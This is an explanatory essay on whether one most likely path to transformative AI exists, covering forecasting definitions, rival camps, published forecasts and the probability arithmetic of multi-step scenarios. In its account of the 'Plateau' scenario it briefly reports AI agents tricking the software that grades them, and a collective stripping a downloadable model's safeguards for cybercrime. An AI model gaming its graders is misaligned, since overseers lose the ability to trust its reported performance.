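# Is there one most likely path to transformative AI? The case for and against a single expected trajectory

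## What is a mainline forecast, and what would it have to predict?

In artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting, a mainline is the single sequence of developments that a forecaster treats as expected. For example, AI systems might take over most programming and then most AI research, after which progress speeds up, one company pulls ahead, and governments react late. Another forecaster would change the order, lengthen the gaps or drop a step, and some decline to name any single sequence. They disagree partly about AI and partly about the word "mainline", which people use in at least four ways.

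### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, coined the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and set the bar at a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more concrete test, AI qualifies if it can do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages, or if it drives the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

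Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) and superintelligence (one that far exceeds them) are defined by what a system can do. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry draws this contrast explicitly. A system that is worse than people at most things could still count as transformative if it sped up one important science enough. Karnofsky wanted a broad definition that didn't specify how the transition would happen, because he thought many routes could lead to it and that not all of them required copying most of what a human brain does.

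Forecasters also define transformative AI differently. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, sets the threshold at AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Other forecasters use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Doubling the rate of technological progress is very different from multiplying economic growth by ten, so two forecasts of "transformative AI" may be about different events.

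### Date, path and end state

A forecast of transformative AI can predict when it arrives, the path to it, or the state of the world afterwards. The path consists of a series of AI capability developments, their order and spacing, and the main events that shape them.

People can be confident about when transformative AI will arrive, what it will be able to do, or the order of the steps toward it, and have little idea about the other two. Someone who extrapolates trends in computing power may feel fairly sure of the decade but have no view on which company, country or method will get there. Someone else may be sure that AI will eventually do every job that people now do at a computer, but refuse to guess the year or the steps. A third person may hold firm views about the order (programming first, then AI research, then other office work, with manual trades far behind) but find it equally plausible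 that the sequence starts next year or in fifteen years.

A forecaster who moves the date of transformative AI by a decade usually has to revise the path as well. As Ord points out, the longer transformative AI takes, the less the world it arrives in will resemble today's. Other companies may lead, other governments will be in office, and the core technology may have changed.

Even the date in a forecast is ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widely used products contain it; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist and an economist can give dates fifteen years apart and both be right, because the computer scientist usually means the first moment and the economist the last. The gaps can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity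 gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so that figure doesn't carry over directly to AI. A path forecast therefore also has to predict how long the gap will be.

### The main branch points

A branch point is a place where the path can go in two or more ways. To describe a path, a forecast has to predict the outcome at each major branch point, of which six matter most.

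A mainline forecast would first have to predict which work AI takes over first. One candidate is programming. The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario AI 2027, tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Another candidate is routine office work. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, counts AI agents as economically useful once they can reliably plan and carry out, on their own, well-defined mental tasks that take more than five steps and are common in low- and average-paid jobs. The early effects would appear mostly inside AI companies if programming came first, but would be widely visible if office work did.

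The forecast would next have to predict whether automating AI research speeds up AI progress. The Centre's threshold is AI that could make the whole research and development process at least three times as fast, even if nobody has used it that way yet. After that comes takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues describe three views: continuous improvement over years, a feedback loop that packs years of progress into months or weeks, and bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas that hold progress back however much research AI does. They also caution that automating more of the work that goes into research does not guarantee more results, since that automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

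"Fast" and "slow" takeoff are also defined in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, and calls it slow if that takes decades or longer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls it slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

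A third branch point is whether present methods, which essentially involve training large neural networks with ever more data and computing power, are enough. If they are, the path is mostly a continuation with refinements. Otherwise, it includes at least one invention that nobody has made yet, perhaps after a plateau. On a stronger version of this second view, present systems also cannot invent their own successors, so people would have to do it. The answer therefore changes the odds at the previous branch point.

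How fast firms adopt the systems can differ from how fast the systems improve. If the systems improved rapidly but firms adopted them slowly, progress would be dramatic inside laboratories and there would be little to see outside them. Even gradual improvement could transform the economy if firms adopted the systems rapidly.

A mainline forecast would also have to predict how many developers are in the lead. The Centre calls a developer a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of all others, whether it is a company, a government project or an international consortium. The alternatives include a close race between several companies, near parity between the United States and China, and powerful models that anyone can download and run.

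Finally, AI development may slow because a company's own safety policy requires it to stop, or because a government restricts training. The Centre's most demanding case is a binding agreement among at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, to restrict the development of models above some threshold.

The Centre worked with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 possible combinations of answers, not counting differences in order or timing. The Centre ruled out many of them. For instance, it excluded worlds without an international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its leading Chinese rival. It also excluded an escalating US–China race without automated AI research. That second exclusion rests on a judgement about how governments behave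 rather than on logic, and someone else might have kept the race in.

This sifting produced a handful of scenarios. A scenario is a concrete description of one possible path, with or without a probability. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five for the Centre and does not offer any of them as the prediction. The Centre did not select them by likelihood alone. It explained that it left out worlds with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more for policy, not because such worlds were unlikely. A set of scenarios is therefore not necessarily a set of the most likely paths.

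### Distribution, mode and median

To compare likelihoods, a forecaster needs a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possibility considered, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The simplest case is a distribution over dates, such as this invented one for the arrival of some AI milestone.

| Years from now | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | 15% | 15% |
| 5–10 | 25% | 40% |
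| 10–15 | 18% | 58% |
| 15–20 | 12% | 70% |
| 20–25 | 9% | 79% |
| 25–30 | 6% | 85% |
| More than 30, or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely value, here the five-year block from year 5 to year 10. The median is the value with a 50% chance on either side. The running total passes 50% between years 10 and 15, so the median falls there, later than the mode. This happens because the distribution is right-skewed, rising quickly to a peak and then trailing off slowly towards late dates. If someone reports the mode as "my forecast", the period they name has a 75% chance of being wrong, including a 60% chance of being too early.

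Ord argues that no single number summarizes a distribution of this shape well. An academic who names a year may mean the median, but Ord observes that most listeners will take it as the date after which they can complain that the predicted event hasn't happened.

Forecasting paths raises two problems that forecasting dates does not. Paths have no natural order, so a distribution over them has a mode but no median. And if a forecaster combines the most likely answers at each branch point, the result need not be the most likely path, and the answers may not even be consistent with each other.

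The mode also depends on how finely the forecaster divides up the possibilities. If the table used ten-year blocks, the most likely block would be the first ten years, with 40%, even though the forecaster's beliefs hadn't changed. Similarly, "AI automates AI research and progress speeds up" is bound to be more probable than any detailed story in which that happens. A comparison between paths is only fair if their descriptions are equally detailed.

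### Four meanings of "mainline"

In the most demanding sense, a mainline is a path with a probability above 50%, which makes it more likely than all the alternatives combined. Such a path is a dominant mainline. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah understood "mainline" roughly this way in the discussion that closed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a series of debates organised by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The 50% threshold applies to the whole path, which may fall far short of it even if every step is more likely than not.

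The participant Vaniver offered the weaker reading, in which the mainline is a plurality path. Such a path is more likely than any other single path described in equal detail, though its probability may be far below 50%. The forecaster holds a few worked-out hypotheses, perhaps two to five, and reweights them as evidence comes in. The mainline is whichever hypothesis has the most weight at the time.

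John Wentworth, another participant, described using a concrete future to check whether a forecaster's beliefs are compatible. Suppose a forecaster believes that competition tends to stay fierce, safety rules tend to get stricter, and progress tends not to slow. Each belief may sound reasonable alone, so the forecaster tests them together by looking for one concrete future in which all three hold. Engineers similarly check a list of requirements by looking for one design that meets them all. If no such future turns up, some of the beliefs probably conflict. If one does, the beliefs are compatible, and the example also shows which details they determine and which they leave open. Wentworth was explicit that passing this check does not make the example probable.

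The last meaning is a plan to work from. Vaniver compared this to the plan of a start-up founder, who needs one in which everything works but thinks events almost certainly won't follow it exactly.

Suppose a forecaster gives the most likely path 12%, the runner-up 8%, and spreads the remaining 80% over several dozen others with less than 8% each. If "mainline" means a path above 50%, this forecaster has none. If it means the most likely path, the mainline is the path at 12%. If it means an illustrative example, any of these paths will do as long as it is coherent, even one at 1%. If it means a path chosen for planning, there is a mainline if the forecaster's organisation has picked one, even if another path is more likely. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore disagree about whether AI has a mainline.

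### Deep uncertainty and the exact question

All of this assumes that the forecaster can assign the probabilities. Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds that they may also not know, or not agree on, how to value the possible outcomes.

A forecaster with a wide distribution, like the one behind the table above, is very unsure when the milestone will arrive but has settled on definite odds. Under deep uncertainty, informed people would fill in quite different tables, or could not say which table to use. People use the term loosely, and Ord calls AI timelines "deeply uncertain" while drawing a distribution of his own. Clearer definitions would remove only some of the disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation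 and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

The question has two parts. Does any path to transformative AI, described in enough detail to settle the main branch points, deserve a probability above 50%? If none does, how probable is the most likely path, and how much weight should forecasters and planners give it relative to the alternatives?

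## Do forecasters agree on one path?

Forecasters do not agree on one path. As of late 2026, the best-known forecasts describe roughly three. In the first, AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply within a year or two. In the second, AI keeps improving but reshapes the economy over decades, as electricity did. In the third, present methods stall short of human-level ability until somebody invents better ones. Sarma and colleagues call the three camps scaling maximalists, economic skeptics and paradigm shift advocates, and caution that many experts hold a mixture of these views.

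### Automated AI research

The AI Futures Project has worked out the fast path in the most detail. In its account, AI first automates programming, with the Automated Coder described above, and then AI research. The milestone for AI research is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The path then leads to systems that are better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, and then to superintelligence.

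*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' timelines had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, then gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

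The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal benchmark scores, computing budgets and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which fits the estimate by Lifland and colleagues that AI now multiplies the pace of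 progress by 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4%.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

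The companies describe the same path with less precise dates. Sarma and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI with strong programming and research skills to build its own successors, which would then do the same. His co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much". OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, a little later than the AI Futures date, though that researcher might not meet the AI Futures definition.

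Even people who take the fast path seriously disagree about whether to expect it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in that community still think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months away, but that Paul Christiano sees a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months.

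This path would seem less likely if AI did more and more of the research at these companies without their models improving any faster, or if a large gap between benchmark results and ordinary work persisted. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such a gap already exists. He compares time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. On real work at 80% success, he puts the horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and about sixteen inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmark performance are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

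Part of that gap arises because METR times its benchmark tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. If horizons kept doubling every few months, AI would close that quickly, so Naam's evidence about the trend matters more than the gap itself. He finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. But his data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic. Anthropic could be accelerating on well-specified problems even if AI still fails at much of the messier work elsewhere.

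### A normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the slow path its name in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. On this path, new capabilities may appear quickly. Companies then build products around them, and other firms spend years working out how to use those products. Large changes in productivity and employment come last, and Sarma and colleagues report that economic skeptics expect them in the 2040s or later. The eventual effects could be profound, but on the scale of the internet or the smartphone, and societies would have time to adapt.

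Several things could slow the later steps. Regulators have to approve some uses, somebody has to accept liability when a system fails, and work in the physical world needs robots and factories. Workers and voters may also resist. Economists describe part of the delay as a productivity J-curve, in which firms first have to invest in training and reorganisation and the economic gains come only afterwards.

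The evidence is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, but using a chatbot is very different from rebuilding a business around AI. A study of the Danish labour market found minimal effects through early 2024. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Both studies predate the systems of 2026, so neither is good evidence of AI's current effect on productivity. The programmers' misjudgement still matters because part of the case for the fast path relies on self-reports. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI.

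Deep adoption within a few years would count against slow diffusion, especially if AI systems overcame the obstacles to their own use. For example, a system that learned a firm's procedures on the job could remove much of the need for reorganisation. Current economic data can't settle the matter, because aggregate effects would be small both if adoption were going to be slow and in the early years of a technology that later transformed the economy.

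Fast progress inside AI companies would not refute this view either. Someone can accept METR's figures and still expect hospitals, builders and government departments to change slowly. The normal-technology view therefore differs from the fast-path view mainly on what happens after research speeds up, although people who hold it may doubt the speed-up too.

### New methods

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack an internal model of the world, have no grounding in the senses and cannot plan. He proposes a different architecture that would learn abstract representations by observing the world instead of by predicting the next piece of text. In 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and could take much longer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more doubtful and questions how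 far deep learning in general can go.

On this path, AI keeps getting better at benchmarks and well-defined work. Then the gains stop carrying over to unfamiliar problems, and extra spending on training brings smaller and smaller improvements. Progress towards human-level AI resumes only when researchers eventually find a new method. According to Sarma and colleagues, the more optimistic members of this camp expect human-level AI in the mid-2030s to 2040s, and the sceptical ones expect it in the 2050s or later.

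*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes a scenario called "Plateau" in which progress stalls. AI companies run short of good training data, and their agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the tasks. Investors lose interest. Capabilities level off by late 2026, and early in 2027 the leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run. This timeline fits poorly with METR's findings. METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic and saw no significant bottleneck that would soon stop further progress. Those findings don't rule out a later stall, or one that affects only tasks whose answers are hard to check.

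The most informative test would be how well the largest models handle unfamiliar problems. Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more. If those models reason well about cause and effect, and stay reliable through long chains of steps in new domains, the case for new methods weakens. Better benchmark scores alone would be weak evidence, since both sides expect them.

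A forecaster can believe that AI needs new methods and still expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide). In April he had listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems researchers still had to solve, so he presumably expects solutions soon.

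A small poll suggests that this combination is fairly common. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. About 52% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 26% thought present methods might be enough, and 19% thought they were enough. But 66% also thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have held that view while also thinking a breakthrough was needed. The sample is too small and informal to establish what the field believes, but it shows why a forecast of the date is a poor guide to the path someone expects.

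### The published forecasts

Larger surveys focus mostly on dates. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys thousands of AI researchers. The most recent results that Sarma and colleagues report are from 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who takes part. The table compares the central forecasts from these three sources with those of Hassabis and the AI Futures Project.

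| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human ones without AI | Probably 2027, with no deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
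| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, by the site's own criteria | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top-tenth professionals across non-physical work at up to five times human cost | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The 2050 figure is the median date if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the institute's median expert gave an 80% chance. The wording of the panel's definition follows Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, who compares how several groups define AGI. Lee's main complaint is that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Without a definition, nobody can score that prediction next year or say which of the others it contradicts.

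None of these groups has agreed on a date, but those whose past forecasts are available have moved toward sooner dates. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. In 2020, Metaculus users expected AGI in about 2070, but by early 2026 they expected it in about 2033. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI might still be five to ten years away.

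### How much definitions explain

Some of the spread in the table comes from how the questions were worded. In one AI Impacts survey, asking about the full automation of labour instead of every task moved the median by 69 years. Sarma and colleagues add that framing the same definition differently can shift the answer by another ten to fifteen years. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for "weakly general" AI was August 2028, four years earlier than the forecast for a general system. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting sites need criteria they can verify, which tend to be narrower and easier to meet than what most people mean by AGI.

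However, different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered AI that beats professionals in the top tenth, a lower standard, yet its median forecast is 2050. If definitions were the main source of disagreement, the panel's date should be earlier.

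The panel does add a limit on cost, but that probably explains only a few years of the gap. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written largely at Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system a thousand times too expensive would meet the limit in about five years. New evidence doesn't explain the gap either, because the panel answered before METR's report and so did Kokotajlo, when he gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance before 2029. So these forecasters do disagree about what AI will be able to do.

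Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three of the branch points already described: whether present methods are enough, how fast firms adopt AI, and how fast takeoff is. The first two questions each have two main positions and the last has three, which gives twelve combinations. Not all of them make sense, since someone who thinks deep learning is a dead end has little reason to predict the speed of takeoff yet, but many do. For example, an expert might expect present methods to suffice, AI research to run into persistent bottlenecks, and firms to adopt whatever AI exists very fast, which doesn't match the path any of the three camps expects.

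Experts also disagree widely about specific steps, even when they agree on the definition. In its 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar reward, by 2040. A quarter of them put the probability at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. Genewein and colleagues already list OpenAI's AI-assisted proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, announced in 2026. One of the prizes is for a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, so the more cautious quarter may be badly wrong if the proof qualifies.

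### Reports that name no single path

Several organisations have looked at the same evidence and chosen not to name a most likely path. Sarma and colleagues endorse no forecast or scenario, and advise governments to prepare for a range of futures. Their report is meant to cover the whole range, but they mostly assume that the current trend of investment and improvement will continue, and leave the possibility of a long stagnation largely unexplored.

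CFG organises its five scenarios around two questions: whether automated research drives rapid progress, and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. Each scenario then splits into two endings. In "Plateau", the ending depends on the leading company's last great training run. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and useful but limited tools spread at a pace people can cope with. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon matches it with a model anyone can download. A research collective removes the model's safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions for a wave of automated cybercrime. Even someone certain about the first two years of this scenario would therefore have little idea how it ended.

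Genewein and colleagues begin where most forecasts stop, at human-level AGI, and ask how AI might develop into a superintelligence that outperforms large organisations of people. They identify four routes:

- further scaling of AGI systems
- new paradigms to replace present methods
- large collectives of AI agents working together
- recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better systems

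These routes can operate in parallel. For instance, automated research might produce a new paradigm, which companies might then scale up. It may therefore be a mistake to ask which single route AI will take, or whether scaling or new methods will lead to AGI.

They also give a mathematical reason to distrust a central forecast. They estimate that effective compute, their measure of growth, increases each year by a factor of about 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from more spending and 3 from more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, so ten years of steady growth would yield a ten-billion-fold increase. But they also cite an estimate of 6 a year for algorithms, which would double the yearly growth factor and make the ten-year projection 1,024 times larger. The range would widen further if AI also sped up its own development. They conclude that in such conditions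 the mean or median "may not be very informative for decision-making".

### What the camps share

Despite their disagreement, none of the three camps expects AI to stay as it is. Even if the best models stopped improving, present abilities would keep getting cheaper. If costs fell fourfold each year, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Genewein and colleagues expect falling costs alone to bring some industrial-scale automation of mental work. CFG also considers a future without disruption unlikely, because wide adoption of existing AI could change how people work.

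People on different sides also want the same evidence about how much of the leading companies' research AI is doing and how much this speeds up their progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR is among those most worried about the fast path, and Mother Jones reports that she thinks the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that METR's report "is missing too much". Naam called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible. McCandlish defends them by saying the details could help competitors go faster, but accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

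The accounts even begin in much the same way. In both the AI Futures forecasts and CFG's "Plateau", AI takes on programming, mathematics and other work with checkable answers early, and in "Plateau" coding agents are routine by mid-2026. Economic skeptics expect work that depends on robots, regulators and reorganised firms to change later. A forecaster could reasonably be confident about this part of the order. Forecasters disagree about what happens once AI can do most of the checkable work inside an AI company: the rest of the research, and then the rest of the economy, could follow within months, within decades or only after another invention.

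## How probable can the single most likely path be?

A path that specifies what happens at each main branch point will usually have a probability well below 50%, even if the forecaster is fairly confident about each one. It may still be several times as likely as any alternative. Its probability depends partly on the world and partly on the forecaster's choices, such as how much detail to include.

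### Multiplying the steps

If a path passes eight independent branch points and the forecaster is 75% confident about each, the path's probability is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 750 would still be on the path after the first branch point, about 563 after the second, 422 after the third, and only about 100 after the eighth.

Eight branch points with two outcomes each allow 256 paths. The expected path is far from dominant, but it is still the most likely by a wide margin. Its closest rivals, which differ from it at exactly one branch point, each have a probability of about 3.3%.

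For the whole path to have a 50% probability, the forecaster would need to be about 92% confident at each of the eight branch points. With only the six main branch points described earlier, the forecaster would still need to be about 89% confident at each, and informed people disagree sharply about at least three of the six.

The arithmetic is based on the conjunction rule: two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. The rule holds whether or not the events are independent. So adding a detail to a story can lower its probability but never raise it.

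### Why detailed stories seem likely

People break this rule easily. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 students as an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

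Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. To check, the two psychologists asked another 119 people to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the combination higher. The share favoring the combination was lower when students had to choose which statement to bet on (56%) and among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses (36%).

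The experiment closest to AI forecasting involved 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Students made a similar mistake about floods, giving 2.2% to a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

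In both cases the longer story supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both happening. Many AI scenarios have the same form. For example, a theft of model weights intensifies a race between countries, the race weakens safety rules, and the weak rules let a flawed system out. Because each event explains the next, adding events can make the story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticizes futurists for this in his essay *Burdensome Details*. He interrupts an imagined story about an arms race to ask how the storyteller knows that the country will be China.

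Scenarios also make an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A forecaster can describe a rapid takeoff as a chain of likely steps. A stall might come from a war over Taiwan, an electricity shortage, a financial crash or a technical problem nobody has noticed yet, and a story in which one of these happens, without saying which, isn't very vivid. Forecasters who start from a single main scenario are therefore likely to underestimate the combined probability of the alternatives, even if they're right that each one is improbable.

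### When branch points are linked

The branch points in AI aren't really independent. Whether present methods are enough, for example, affects the odds that automated research speeds up progress.

To see how much such links can help, suppose that there is a 60% chance that the world is favourable to the forecaster's path, in which case each of eight branch points goes the expected way with a probability of 90%. Otherwise each goes the expected way with a probability of 52.5%. The forecaster's overall confidence at each branch point is still 75%, since 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 52.5% = 75%. But the probability of the whole path is now

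0.6 × 0.9⁸ + 0.4 × 0.525⁸ ≈ 0.258 + 0.002 ≈ 26%.

The path is more than two and a half times as likely as before because the expected outcomes now tend to occur together. Each one is evidence that the world is favourable, which makes the next more probable. After seven expected outcomes in a row, the forecaster should be about 98% sure that the world is favourable and give the expected outcome at the eighth branch point a probability of 89% instead of 75%.

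Even so, the path remains less likely than not. In a world known to be favourable, eight steps at 90% each still give it only a 43% chance. For the path to reach 50% with the chance of a favourable world still at 60%, each branch point in that world would have to go the expected way about 98% of the time. In the most extreme case, a single hidden cause decides all eight branch points at once, and the path has a probability of 75%. The probability cannot go higher, because no path can be more probable than its least certain step.

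Correlations between steps can also make a path less likely. Very fast progress, for example, might alarm governments and make restrictions more likely. A path that combines rapid automation of research with little government interference would then be less probable than the product of the two separate estimates. A forecaster who uses correlation to defend a most likely path has to show that the correlations mostly make that path more probable.

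### Adding up the waiting times

A path also includes how long each step takes. Adding up the most likely duration of each step will usually give a total that is too short.

Suppose there are five independent steps, each starting when the previous one ends. Each step's duration follows a lognormal distribution, which has no negative values and a long tail of high ones. If the median is one year and sigma, which sets the spread, is 1, each step has a 68% chance of taking between 0.37 and 2.7 years. Its most likely duration is 0.37 years, a little over four months.

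| | One step | Five times that figure | Total for all five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mode | 0.37 years | 1.8 years | about 5.3 years |
| Median | 1 year | 5 years | about 7.1 years |
| Mean | 1.65 years | 8.2 years | 8.2 years |

The mode and median of the total come from the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, which treats the total as lognormal with the correct mean and variance.

Adding the most likely duration (the mode) of each of the five steps gives 1.8 years, but the chance of finishing that soon is under 2%. A step can finish at most 0.37 years sooner than its mode, but it can overrun by several years, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five takes more than 2.7 years. Adding the medians gives five years, which is better but still optimistic, because the chance of finishing by then is roughly one in four. Adding the means does give the mean of the total, which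 is not generally true of modes or medians.

People who estimate the cost of large projects face the same problem. *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, explains how they can handle it by simulation. Analysts give each part of a project its own distribution of possible costs, draw a random cost from each, add up the results and repeat this thousands of times. The total tends to follow a lognormal distribution because many parts are skewed towards high costs. An AI forecaster could do the same with the time each step takes.

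The size of the error depends on how closely the steps are linked. If a single cause stretched or shrank all five by the same factor, the total would be five times the length of one step. Its mode would then be 1.8 years, the sum of the five modes, and its median five years, though the mean would still be 8.2. Overlap between steps would shorten the total. AI research may have a good deal of both linkage and overlap, since more computing power could speed up several steps at once and companies work on many problems in parallel. A forecaster who adds up modes relies heavily on these effects, often without noticing.

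### The most likely path may be unrepresentative

If each pixel in a 100-pixel image independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white, the single most likely image is completely black. It is about seven times as likely as any particular image with 51 black pixels and 49 white ones. But roughly 10²⁹ images have that mixture and only one is all black, so someone generating images at random would practically never see the most likely one.

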